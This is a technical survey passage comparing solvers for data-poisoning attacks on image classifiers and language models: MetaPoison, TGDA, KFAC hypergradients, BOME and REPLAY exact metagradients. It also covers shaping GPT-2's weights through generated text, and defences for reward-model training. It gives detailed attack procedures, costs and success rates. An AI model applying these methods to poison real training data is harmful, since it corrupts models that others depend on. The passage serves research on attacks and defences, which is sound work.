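In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) unrolled only two training steps at a time, across many training runs, instead of unrolling a single run at length. They contrasted this with the 60 to 200 steps that they said back-gradient optimisation had needed "for deep networks", but those figures come from the linear classifiers and the ten-neuron network.

MetaPoison is a targeted, clean-label attack. In a typical experiment, the attacker picks a photograph of a bird and slightly alters photographs of dogs, so that a model trained on them classifies that one bird as a dog. The algorithm works as follows:

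1. The attacker starts 24 surrogate models from different random parameters and trains them to different stages, from untrained to about 23 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. The attacker copies each surrogate, trains the copy for two steps on data that includes the poisons, and measures how far it is from giving the target the wrong label.
3. The attacker averages this loss over the 24 copies, differentiates it with respect to the pixels of the poisons, and updates them. Any change beyond the allowed limits is cut back.
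4. Each original surrogate then trains for another epoch on clean data. A surrogate that reaches the last stage starts again from new random parameters.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 sixty times. Each repetition runs two training steps on each of 24 surrogates, and differentiating back through those steps doubles the work, giving $2 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 5{,}760$ forward and backward passes per poison. An earlier attack, which made poisons resemble the target in the model's internal features, took 12,000, but MetaPoison's figure excludes the initial training of the surrogates. Computing 500 poisons took about six GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, or five hours when the attacker loaded surrogates that were already trained.

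With those 500 poisons, which make up 1% of the training set, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded against victims trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. For dogs and birds, the success rate was 72% on ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers. The earlier feature-based attack never succeeded in this setting. When the victim fine-tuned a whole network whose starting parameters the attacker knew, MetaPoison had a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons, or 0.05% of the training data.

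Poisons computed on ResNet-20 also succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other architectures tested. Huang and colleagues uploaded some of them to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hid its architecture and training procedure from users. More than 15% of the attacks there succeeded with a budget of 0.5%. MetaPoison was much weaker as an indiscriminate attack, raising the general error rate by only a few percentage points.

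Surprisingly, two steps are enough, even though the victims trained for 200 epochs, or about 80,000 steps. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that the error from truncating an unrolling falls exponentially with the number of unrolled steps. But the rate depends on the curvature, and in the flat direction of the ridge example, two steps capture only 2% of the poison's final effect.

Short unrolling seems to work because small effects accumulate. In one experiment with a 10% budget, the average loss on the surrogates fell from about 9 to 4, but it had to fall below zero for the target to be misclassified. The poisons therefore did not usually change the target's predicted label within two steps, but they did in many victim models trained to the end. The attacker needs each poison to push in a useful direction at every stage of training, and a short unrolling measures that push without predicting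 the final model.

The attacker's loss was also a poor measure of progress. It levelled off after about 25 updates, but the poisons kept getting more effective against fully trained victims for up to 200 updates.

Huang and colleagues varied the parts of the algorithm separately. Poisons made with a single surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random parameters raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. One unrolled step was clearly too few, but two to nine steps gave about the same result, and twelve was slightly better. Averaging over more surrogates therefore helped much more than unrolling more steps on each one.

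### Generating poisons in bulk

Other researchers kept implicit differentiation and looked for a way to handle the inverse Hessian with less computation. *Influence functions* apply the formula at a trained model to estimate how a small change to one training example would move the parameters. Koh and Liang used them for poisoning in 2017, on about 2,000 photographs of dogs and fish. They froze a network's feature extractor and trained only its last layer, which made the inner problem convex. In this setting, a single poison could change the model's predicted label for a target. Lu and colleagues note that these estimates are generally accurate for convex models, but later work found them inaccurate for neural networks.

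Lu and colleagues' own attack, *total gradient descent ascent* (TGDA), recomputes the implicit hypergradient as the surrogate trains. The attacker moves up the hypergradient to increase the validation loss, while the surrogate moves down the ordinary gradient to reduce its training loss. Conjugate gradient handles the inverse Hessian. By default, the surrogate takes 20 steps for each attacker step.

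The other new element is a *generator*, a second neural network $G_\phi$ that turns a clean image $x$ and its label $y$ into a poisoned image $G_\phi(x,y)$. The attacker optimises the generator's parameters $\phi$ instead of the pixels of each poison. One hypergradient with respect to $\phi$ improves all the poisons together, so the running time does not grow with the number of poisons. Before the attack, the attacker trains the generator to reproduce clean images, so that its first poisons look like ordinary data.

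Lu and colleagues claim that TGDA is significantly more effective than earlier attacks and at least ten times as fast. Using a 3% poisoning budget, they compared it with back-gradient optimisation on MNIST and with an indiscriminate version of MetaPoison on CIFAR-10. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points and each attack's running time.

| Victim and data | Back-gradient | MetaPoison | TGDA |
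|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.53 in 27 hours | – | 2.79 in 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 0.37 in 239 hours | – | 1.50 in 15 hours |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.09 in 2,153 hours | – | 1.11 in 75 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | – | 1.13 in 35 hours | 4.29 in 42 hours |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | – | 2.05 in 108 hours | 5.54 in 162 hours |

Back-gradient optimisation took between 16 and 29 times as long as TGDA, but much of TGDA's advantage comes from producing the poisons together. MetaPoison also updates its poisons together, and it was faster than TGDA on both CIFAR-10 models, even though the TGDA runs used eight GPUs in parallel. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that unrolling two training steps takes much less time than computing their total gradient. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, they had to split the dataset into eight parts and run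 the attack separately on each.

TGDA did more damage than the other two attacks in every comparison, but the attacks differed in several ways besides the solver. Huang and colleagues designed MetaPoison for single targets and strictly limited how much each pixel may change. TGDA has no such explicit limit and relies on the generator's pretraining to keep the poisons realistic.

Without this pretraining, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.26 points instead of 2.79 for logistic regression, and by 0.41 instead of 1.11 for the convolutional network on MNIST. A good starting point for the generator contributed at least as much to the attack as a more accurate hypergradient plausibly could have.

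Lu and colleagues also varied the number of steps taken at each level of the problem. The attack had almost no effect if the surrogate never retrained on the poisons, so it needs some response from the inner problem. Giving the attacker 20 steps for every surrogate step, instead of the reverse, took about ten times as much computation. It raised the damage from 2.79 to 3.06 points for logistic regression and from 1.50 to 1.71 for the three-layer network. When both sides took 20 steps, the attack was weaker than in the default setting.

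The choice of surrogate could matter more than these adjustments. Poisons computed on the convolutional MNIST network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, compared with 2.79 points for poisons computed on logistic regression itself. Poisons computed on logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points.

Even the best results were modest. Lu and colleagues wanted the drop in accuracy to be far larger than the share of poison, as it can be with simpler models. In their MNIST tests of TGDA, 3% poison lowered accuracy by at most 3.22 points. They still thought the attack required too much computation for deeper networks and for larger datasets such as ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs.

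### Approximating the curvature

Conjugate gradient takes up much of the time in TGDA because every correction needs another Hessian-vector product. An attacker can instead replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert.

The simplest approximation replaces the curvature matrix with the identity matrix. In the ridge example, this changes the curvature from 7 to 1 and makes the hypergradient seven times too large, which the attacker could correct with a smaller step. But if the model had a second parameter with a curvature of 0.1, the same push would eventually move it 70 times as far as the first, and the approximation would treat both parameters alike. The hypergradient would then point in the wrong direction, which no single step size can correct.

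Another approximation uses the *Neumann series*,

$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots,$$

which converges if the loss is scaled so that its curvature lies between 0 and 2. Each further term takes one Hessian-vector product. Stopping the series early has the same effect as unrolling a few steps from a model that is already trained, so it also underestimates the effect of a poison along flat directions.

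*Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (KFAC) keeps more of the curvature without repeated Hessian-vector products. Optimisation researchers introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) uses it to compute hypergradients. KFAC makes a series of simplifications so that the inverse of the curvature matrix is practical to compute.

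First, it replaces the Hessian with the *generalised Gauss-Newton matrix*, which drops the terms containing second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. The resulting approximation to the loss has no directions in which it curves downwards. KFAC then treats each layer separately, ignoring how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another.

Within a layer, the matrix is an average over training examples. Each example contributes a product of two smaller matrices, one built from the inputs to the layer and the other from the gradients at its outputs. KFAC averages the two kinds of matrix separately and multiplies the averages:

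$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx B \otimes A.$$

Here $A$ describes the inputs, $B$ describes the output gradients, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of $B$ by the whole of $A$. The formula is exact only if the input and gradient parts are uncorrelated. Suppose a layer has one weight, and two training examples have squared inputs of 1 and 3 and squared gradients of 1 and 3, respectively. The exact value is the average of the products, $(1+9)/2=5$, but the formula gives the product of the averages, $2\times2=4$.

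In return, the inverse becomes easy to compute. If $V$ contains the derivatives of the attacker's objective with respect to the layer's weights, arranged in the same shape as the weights, then multiplying by the inverse curvature gives

$$B^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}.$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its full curvature matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, or about 4 terabytes. The matrices $A$ and $B$ have a million entries each and together take 8 megabytes. Inverting them takes on the order of $10^9$ operations instead of $10^{18}$. In practice, the attacker adds a small constant to the diagonal of each matrix, because directions with almost no curvature would otherwise dominate the inverse.

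Liao and colleagues checked the accuracy of these approximations on linear regression, where they could compute the true inverse. With 100 data points and 500 parameters, KFAC's error was below 1%, compared with 8% for ten steps of conjugate gradient, 14% for a Neumann series of 50 terms, and 49% for the identity matrix. The test favours KFAC because its factorisation is exact for linear regression, apart from sampling noise. With ten parameters, ten steps of conjugate gradient were about ten times as accurate as KFAC.

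KFAC also scaled to BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The task was data cleaning, which is like poisoning with the opposite aim. Some training labels are wrong, and the outer problem chooses a weight for every training example so that the trained model does better on clean validation data. When the inner problem trained all the layers, KFAC took about 33 minutes on a dataset of questions, compared with 77 for conjugate gradient and 145 for a ten-term Neumann series. KFAC was also the most accurate on that dataset, but on another the three methods' accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other.

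For poisoning, Liao and colleagues replaced TGDA's treatment of the Hessian with KFAC. This comparison comes closer than the earlier ones to changing only the solver. They again used a poisoning budget of 3% and averaged the results over five runs. BOME is a solver that uses only first derivatives.

| Victim and data | Label flips | BOME | TGDA with Hessian | TGDA with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
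| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.52 | 2.22 in 0.4 hours | 2.78 in 0.7 hours | 5.40 in 0.4 hours |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.05 | 1.63 in 3.0 hours | 1.48 in 7.3 hours | 3.99 in 3.2 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 2.15 in 5.9 hours | 2.04 in 21.5 hours | 3.44 in 6.2 hours |

KFAC made the attack faster and stronger on every model. On the CIFAR-10 network, the attack did about 70% more damage in less than a third of the time. This is the best direct support among these experiments for the idea that a better solver makes poison more effective.

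These results warrant caution. The MNIST results for ordinary TGDA match those of Lu and colleagues almost exactly, but the result for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 is 2.04 points, less than half of their 4.29. The training set-ups probably differed, since clean accuracy was 64.3% in the newer experiment and 69.4% in the older one. KFAC's result of 3.44 points is higher than the baseline in the same experiment but lower than what Lu and colleagues reported for that baseline four years earlier.

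It is also unclear whether KFAC did better because its hypergradients were more accurate, since Liao and colleagues measured the error of the inverse on linear regression but not in the poisoning experiments. Logistic regression has a convex inner problem, where conjugate gradient should work well if run long enough, yet KFAC almost doubled the damage there. The cause could be steadier or larger updates to the generator.

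### Continuing or restarting the inner training

After updating the poisons, an attacker can either restart the surrogate's training or continue from its current parameters, which is called a *warm start*. A warm start saves computation because a small change to the poisons usually changes the solution only a little. But the surrogate's parameters then also reflect earlier versions of the poisons, which the victim never trains on.

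Lu and colleagues compared a warm start in TGDA with a restart, which reset the surrogate to its clean, fully trained parameters every round. The warm start did 1.50 points of damage on the three-layer MNIST network, compared with 1.27 for the restart, and 1.11 compared with 0.80 on the convolutional one. The restart probably did less damage because the surrogate trained for only 20 steps per round, too few for a restarted model to respond fully to the poisons.

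*Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, the 2022 analysis relating hypergradient error to solution quality, studies a solver that restarts the inner problem at every update. It proves that this solver can need as few data samples as the best warm-start methods, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so a warm start is not essential for efficiency in theory. But the proof assumes that the inner problem has a single solution, which is generally not true for deep networks.

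MetaPoison avoids the choice by training its surrogates on clean data and testing the poisons only on temporary copies, so the effects of old poisons don't carry over into the next update. The drawback is that no copy is trained on the poisons for more than two steps.

### Doing without second derivatives

The solvers described so far all differentiate the training loss twice. *Value-function methods* avoid this by comparing two versions of the model. One trains normally and reaches the parameters $\theta^\star$. The other trains on the same data but is also pulled towards the attacker's goal. A penalty of weight $\gamma$ keeps its training loss close to the lowest possible value. If its parameters are $\theta_\gamma$, the hypergradient is approximately

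$$\nabla_\delta L \approx \gamma\left[\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(\delta,\theta^\star) - \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(\delta,\theta_\gamma)\right].$$

Both terms are first derivatives of the training loss with respect to the poison. They show which changes to the poison would make the damaged model fit the training data better relative to the normal model.

In the ridge example with $y=-2$, the normal slope is $3/7$. With $\gamma=1$, favouring a higher validation loss changes the second slope to $1/3$. The derivative of the training loss with respect to the label is $y-\theta$, so the formula gives a hypergradient estimate of $1/3-3/7=-2/21$, or about $-0.095$. The exact value is $-4/49$, or about $-0.082$. With $\gamma=10$, the estimate is within 1.5% of the exact value.

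However, a large penalty amplifies training errors. As $\gamma$ grows, the two models become almost identical, and the formula multiplies their small difference by a large number. With $\gamma=10$ in the ridge example, an error of 0.001 in one of the slopes changes the estimate by about 12%. The attacker has to balance the error from a weak penalty against the errors from incomplete training.

BOME, introduced in 2022, belongs to this family. It approximates the normally trained model with a few gradient steps and adjusts the strength of the penalty as it runs. In the poisoning experiments of Liao and colleagues, it did slightly more damage than ordinary TGDA on both neural networks, and on the CIFAR-10 network it took 5.9 hours instead of 21.5. Using second derivatives therefore gave no advantage with conjugate gradient, but with KFAC the attack took about as long as BOME and did 1.3 to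 3.2 points more damage.

*Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, from 2019, penalizes the size of the training gradient instead of requiring that training has finished. The attacker still needs Hessian-vector products, but no longer has to solve a linear system for each hypergradient.

Liao and colleagues also compared solvers on *unlearnable examples*, where someone slightly alters an entire training set so that models trained on it perform badly on clean data. People have proposed this as a way to protect images from unauthorised use. Lower accuracy on clean data means a stronger effect. The surrogate was a convolutional network, and the victim models included ResNet-18.

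| Method | Accuracy of ResNet-18 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 92.4% | – |
| Implicit differentiation with conjugate gradient | 78.2% | 11.5 hours |
| BOME | 48.1% | 2.2 hours |
| Implicit differentiation with KFAC | 42.3% | 3.8 hours |
| Error minimisation, not bilevel | 32.7% | under 0.5 hours |

The choice of solver made a very large difference among the bilevel methods. But the fastest and most effective method altered the images to minimize the training loss instead of solving the bilevel problem, so that a model could fit the data without learning the features it would need for clean images. This method depends on changing the whole dataset. When Lu and colleagues used it to produce poison equal to only 3% of the training data, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 0.19 points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA.

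### The solvers compared

The table lists each solver's main computational demands and the largest poisoning test among these experiments. It also includes REPLAY, a 2025 method that stores some training states and recomputes the others; the next section covers it. Running times from different rows are not directly comparable because the hardware and victims differed.

| Solver | Memory | Compute | Main approximation | Largest poisoning setting tested |
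|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient (2017) | A few copies of the model | Grows with the number of steps; one poison at a time | Short training, imperfect reversal | Convolutional network, full MNIST, 3% poison |
| Influence functions (2017) | A few lists as long as the parameters | One linear system per estimate | Effect of a small change at a fully trained model | Last layer of a frozen network, about 2,000 images |
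| MetaPoison (2020) | 24 surrogates, two unrolled steps at a time | 5,760 passes per poison; about 6 GPU-hours for 500 | Ignores effects beyond two steps | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 3% poison |
| TGDA (2022) | Surrogate, generator and a few lists as long as the parameters | 162 hours for ResNet-18, using eight GPUs | Partly trained surrogate, approximate linear solve | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 3% poison |
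| BOME (2022) | Two versions of the model | 5.9 hours for a CIFAR-10 convolutional network | Limited penalty, incomplete training | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10, 3% poison |
| REPLAY (2025) | Some of the training states | Repeats parts of training | None for the run it differentiates | See the next section |
| TGDA with KFAC (2026) | Two small matrices per layer, plus surrogate and generator | 6.2 hours for a CIFAR-10 convolutional network | Simplified curvature, no interaction between layers | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10, 3% poison |

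## What did exact gradients through a whole training run achieve?

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues computed hypergradients through complete training runs, without cutting the unrolling short or simplifying the Hessian. They used these hypergradients, which they call metagradients, to poison 2.5% of an image classifier's training data. The classifier's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one point under the same limits. This is the best evidence so far that a better solver makes poison more damaging, but they also changed several things besides the solver.

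### Saving some states and recomputing the rest

Using standard software to differentiate a whole training run at once means storing the result of every intermediate operation, which takes terabytes even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. An attacker who differentiates one training step at a time needs to store only the state at each step, but these states still take 400 gigabytes in the earlier example of a network with 10 million parameters and 10,000 steps.

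Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm stores a few of the states and repeats parts of training to recover the others. The repeated steps must reproduce the original states exactly, so the attacker fixes the order of the data, the random changes to the images and every other source of randomness.

In the simplest version of this idea, the attacker saves every second state and repeats one training step whenever a missing state is needed. This halves the storage and adds half a run of computation. REPLAY does the same thing on several levels, with a number $k$ that the attacker chooses. With 10,000 steps and $k=10$, it works as follows:

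1. The attacker runs through training and saves the state at every 1,000th step, from 0 to 9,000.
2. Starting from step 9,000, the attacker repeats the last 1,000 steps and saves every 100th state.
3. Starting from step 9,900, the attacker repeats the last 100 steps and saves every tenth state.
4. Starting from step 9,990, the attacker repeats the last ten steps, saves every state, and differentiates backwards through them.
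5. The attacker deletes those ten states, goes back to step 9,980, and continues in the same way until the whole run is done.

The saved states form a tree with four levels. The attacker holds at most about ten states per level at a time, or 40 in total. For the example network, this takes 1.6 gigabytes instead of 400. In general, the number of stored states grows in proportion to $k\log_k(T)$, where $T$ is the number of training steps.

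This method requires extra training. By the time the attacker has worked back to the start, each level has taken about 10,000 training steps. Engstrom and colleagues count one run per level and one for training itself, for a total of $1+\log_k(T)$ runs, or five in this example. A larger $k$ uses more memory and less computation.

| Choice of $k$, for 10,000 steps | States stored | Training runs per hypergradient |
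|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 27 | about 14 |
| 10 | about 40 | 5 |
| 100 | about 200 | 3 |

The true amount of computation is higher, because differentiating a training step requires a backward pass through a backward pass. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, each hypergradient in the example needs as much computation as six to seven training runs. The calculation also requires 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the formats often used for training, and it cannot yet use the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training.

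An attack with 100 updates would therefore take as much computation as 600 to 700 training runs, and the updates have to run one after another. This is practical for a classifier that trains in minutes. REPLAY is a more accurate solver, but it removes the memory obstacle by using more computation, and each of its hypergradients takes far longer to compute than MetaPoison's two unrolled steps.

### Why exact hypergradients were useless at first

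When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the exact hypergradients it computed were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation.

Infinite values can arise because the loss of a neural network may curve downwards in some directions. In the ridge example, every training step shrank a small disturbance to the slope. With a curvature of $-0.1$ and the same step size of 0.1, every step would instead multiply the disturbance by 1.01. Over 10,000 steps, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{43}$, which exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent (about $3\times10^{38}$).

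A finite hypergradient can be useless too. It gives the effect of an infinitely small change to the poison, but the attacker has to change the pixels by a definite amount. If the validation loss rises and falls many times within that distance, the slope at the starting point doesn't predict the result. Optimisation theory calls a function *smooth* if its gradient changes slowly between nearby points. For a smooth function, a small enough step along the gradient always brings an improvement, unless the gradient is zero.

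Engstrom and colleagues wanted to know how smoothly a trained model responds to changes in its training data, and they call this property *metasmoothness*. Their test trains the model three times with the same random choices. The first run uses the original data, the second changes the data slightly in a random direction, and the third changes them twice as far in that direction. Each parameter of the trained model therefore makes two moves, one between the first and second runs and one between the second and third. The score is

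$$\hat S=\sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\;\operatorname{sign}(\text{first move of parameter } i)\times\operatorname{sign}(\text{second move of parameter } i),$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between parameter $i$'s values in the first and third runs. If every parameter keeps moving the same way, the score is 1. If every parameter turns back, it is $-1$. Suppose that a model has two parameters. One goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.5, and the other goes from 0 to 0.2 and then back to 0.1. The distances are 0.5 and 0.1, so the score is $(0.5-0.1)/0.6$, or about 0.67.

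The score is easy to compute because it needs only three training runs and no hypergradients. It is also crude, because it tests only one random direction from one starting point. Engstrom and colleagues measured it for many versions of ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, while altering the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Despite the score's crudeness, hypergradients raised the validation loss more effectively in the versions with higher scores.

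Standard versions of the network scored badly. Several changes to the design helped:

- making the layers wider;
- placing *batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network, before each layer's nonlinear function instead of after it;
- scaling down the network's final outputs, by a factor of about ten.

In the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues also replaced max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, with layers that average them. The largest value can switch abruptly from one neighbour to another, while an average changes gradually. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, which were not always smooth.

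Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so parameters with tiny gradients can make the hypergradient explode. Engstrom and colleagues added a small constant under the root to prevent this, and found that they had to choose both its size and the learning rate carefully. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which uses exact hypergradients to trace a model's abilities back to its training examples, also found that whether its results were valid depended on the training recipe.

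### Poisoning 1,000 of 40,000 images

For the attack, Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, and wanted to lower the model's accuracy on test images the attacker had never seen. The victim model was a ResNet-9 with the smooth design.

The attack began with 1,000 unaltered training images. In each round, the attacker trained a new model from a random start on the shuffled, poisoned data, and REPLAY computed the hypergradient of the loss on a sample of validation images. The attacker then moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raised this loss and clipped any value outside the valid range. The attacker changed the labels in the same way, requiring only that they remain valid probabilities, so a poison could be labelled partly as a cat and partly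 as a truck.

Each hypergradient was exact for one random start and one order of the data. Both changed every round, so the poisons could not overfit to a single training run. MetaPoison had tried to prevent the same overfitting by averaging over many surrogate models.

With 2.5% poison, the attack lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, which nearly tripled the error rate. A single-layer network trained on clean data reaches 83%. Lu and colleagues had wanted an attack on deep networks whose damage clearly exceeded the share of poison, and this drop of 14.4 points met that aim. Their TGDA attack had lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 5.54 points with 3% poison, though it was tested on a different network and had no explicit limit on the pixels.

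Engstrom and colleagues compared their attack with *Gradient Canceling*, a 2023 method that first picks damaged parameters and then builds poison to make training converge to them. In their comparison, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point. Its inventors had reported more damage, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every poison be a valid image.

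A real attacker could not make the victim adopt the smooth design, so Engstrom and colleagues also inserted the poisons into the training data of a standard version of the network. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, which is about 70% of the drop on the smooth network. This was a mild test of transfer, because the two networks were closely related.

### What made the attack so strong?

The obvious explanation is that the hypergradients were exact. There is independent evidence that exact hypergradients describe training well. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, uses them to predict how retraining a model without some of its training examples would change its output. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a single hypergradient gives a prediction for every possible subset of the data, and the predictions are nearly perfect. However, these predictions apply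 to a fixed random start and data order, and a victim's training run would share neither with the attacker's.

The comparison with Gradient Canceling cannot show how much exact gradients helped, because the two attacks solve different problems. The REPLAY attack raises the validation loss directly, while Gradient Canceling tries to reach parameters that the attacker chose beforehand. If 1,000 valid images cannot move training to those parameters, Gradient Canceling will fail however accurately it computes the gradients. A controlled test would keep the objective, poisoning budget and smooth network the same, and replace REPLAY with two-step unrolling or KFAC. Engstrom and colleagues did not run this test.

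The experiments show that smoothness matters when every hypergradient is exact, since the same method did much better on smooth training routines than on others. Approximations that take less compute might also work much better on a smooth surrogate. If so, a good part of the gain that seems to come from the solver would be due to the surrogate's design.

The attacker also had great advantages. It knew the victim's clean training data and training procedure, and had 10,000 more images from the same source to measure the damage. Controlling the labels may have helped too, because the attacker could optimise labels and pixels together.

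The attacker could change the poisoned images' pixels by any amount, as long as the colours stayed valid, and the labels did not have to match the pictures. The result therefore concerns the damage poisons can do and doesn't show whether they could escape notice. It also comes from one small dataset and one family of networks.

### Shaping text instead of pixels

An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly in the direction of the hypergradient, but can't do the same to a word, because words are discrete. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* by giving each training text a weight, which multiplies its contribution to the training loss, and computing the hypergradient with respect to the weights. Each text's entry in this hypergradient measures how much a small increase in its weight would help or hurt the goal.

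They then used these values as rewards for a second language model, the *generator*, which wrote the texts. Reinforcement learning made the generator more likely to write texts with high rewards. The hypergradient is exact for the weights but only approximates the effect of changing the generator, which is what Thrush and colleagues wanted. They proved that the approximation is good for a simplified version of their method if the training batches are large and the learning rate is small relative to the number of steps.

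To test how precise this control could be, they tried to draw a QR code in a block of 21 by 21 weights in the output layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each weight had to go up or down during training according to the colour of one square of the code. The generator only paraphrased Wikipedia articles. For each of the generator's 200 updates, GPT-2 trained for 96 steps on 98,304 new paraphrases, which adds up to almost 20 million texts. After training on the final generator's paraphrases, GPT-2's weights contained a code that a phone could scan.

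In a smaller version of the experiment, Thrush and colleagues drew the number 67 in a block of 42 weights. The optimised dataset still looked like ordinary paraphrases of Wikipedia, so a reader could not guess its purpose. They warn that attackers might use the method for subtle poisoning.

As an attack, though, it would have an enormous poisoning budget, because the generator wrote all the data GPT-2 trained on in these experiments. Thrush and colleagues also knew GPT-2's starting parameters and its optimiser. The goals were harmless patterns in the weights, which need not change what the model writes. They ran the QR code experiment only once because of its cost.

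They also worked with a newer model, Llama 3.2, but had the resources to differentiate through only one training step. One step was enough to teach the generator to write in German, Spanish, French or Italian when the goal was to make the trained model better at that language. The articles were in English, and the prompts did not mention translation. With a different goal, the generator learned to produce a random 32-character string that appeared nowhere in its instructions.

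### How much of the run has to be differentiated?

Since a single step succeeded, hypergradients through the whole run may not be necessary. In the experiments with the number 67, Thrush and colleagues compared generators trained with hypergradients through 96, 8 and 1 steps of GPT-2's training. They kept the total number of texts equal and tested each result on 96 steps. Only hypergradients through all 96 steps produced a perfect image, and only on a second attempt with different articles. Overall, they found only a weak relation between the number of steps and success, although longer unrolling made the results more stable.

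The choice of optimiser mattered more. When the calculation trained the model with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the method failed in every task, even with 96 steps. Many approximate methods ignore the optimiser. A one-step hypergradient that models the optimiser correctly may therefore be more useful than a many-step one that doesn't.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) found in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* that differentiating through intermediate lengths of training worked well. They trained *reward models*, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences, and used hypergradients to choose a weight for each training example. They call solving the full problem computationally infeasible. They usually divided each training run into 10 or 20 segments, differentiated through one segment at a time, and updated the example weights after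 each. Using ten segments gives ten times as many updates as differentiating through the whole run at once, for the same amount of training.

Driss and colleagues' surrogate continues from one segment to the next, as with a warm start, and the gains were still large. On questions from science, mathematics and programming, the reward model's test loss fell from 0.663 to 0.557. Segments of only one or a few steps did significantly worse, which they think may explain some earlier failures of such methods. Together with the results of Thrush and colleagues, this suggests that looking more than a few steps ahead helps, but that most of the benefit may not require the complete run.

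Even in their largest experiments, Engstrom and colleagues computed gradients through only the last part of training. Besides poisoning images, they selected training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They computed the effect of adding an example at one late step, so the backward pass only had to reach that step, which was step 2,800 of 3,125 for CLIP and 150 steps before the end for Gemma.

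For CLIP, the selected data still improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on random data. Training Gemma on the selected data instead of all the data raised its accuracy by 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points on two standard tests. The Gemma runs showed signs of overfitting, because the method adjusted about 270,000 counts to suit a handful of example questions. An attacker with a small validation set would face the same problem.

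### Transfer to other models

Exact hypergradients describe the surrogate's training run, so it was unclear whether anything computed from them would work on other models. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues tested this for privacy auditing in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025). *Differentially private* training limits how much any single example can affect a model by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. To check how much such training leaks, an auditor adds some of a set of special examples, called *canaries*, to the data and tries to tell from the finished model which ones it trained on. The more often the auditor guesses correctly, the higher the proven leakage.

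Boglioni and colleagues used REPLAY to optimise the pixels of 1,000 canaries, so that a model would fit the ones in its training data well and the others badly. They computed the canaries on a ResNet-9 with ordinary training, then used them on a larger network with private training. On CIFAR-10, with the weakest privacy setting they tried, they could prove an average leakage of 0.73 out of a theoretical maximum of 8, compared with 0.41 for ordinary images and 0.23 for mislabelled ones. With the strictest setting, which added the most noise, the advantage was inconsistent.

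Examples optimised through one training run can therefore affect a different architecture trained with a different algorithm. Canaries optimised with exact hypergradients beat the standard canaries, but a reviewer suggested a simpler method, which maximises the size of each image's gradient on a surrogate model and does not differentiate through training. It did better than the optimised canaries on CIFAR-10, about equally well on CIFAR-100, and worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

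Driss and colleagues found that weights transfer across a wider range of model sizes. They computed the weights on a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters and reused them to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, all of which improved without further hypergradients. A simple formula that predicts an example's weight from its text also worked on data not used in the optimisation. If poisons transfer as well as weights do, an attacker could compute the hypergradients on a model a fourteenth of the victim's size. These experiments do not test that, because the person who trains the model sets the weights, and an attacker who only supplies data cannot.

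Driss and colleagues tested a defence on a mixture of preferences from human users and up to 10,000 examples that a website had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. Ordinary training on the mixture made the reward model worse, especially when there were few human examples. Training with weights computed to improve performance on a small, trusted dataset restored the model's performance in almost all cases, and the bots' weights fell during the optimisation. An attacker with the same solver might optimise examples against this defence, which these bots had not done.

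## Can an attacker do without the bilevel problem?

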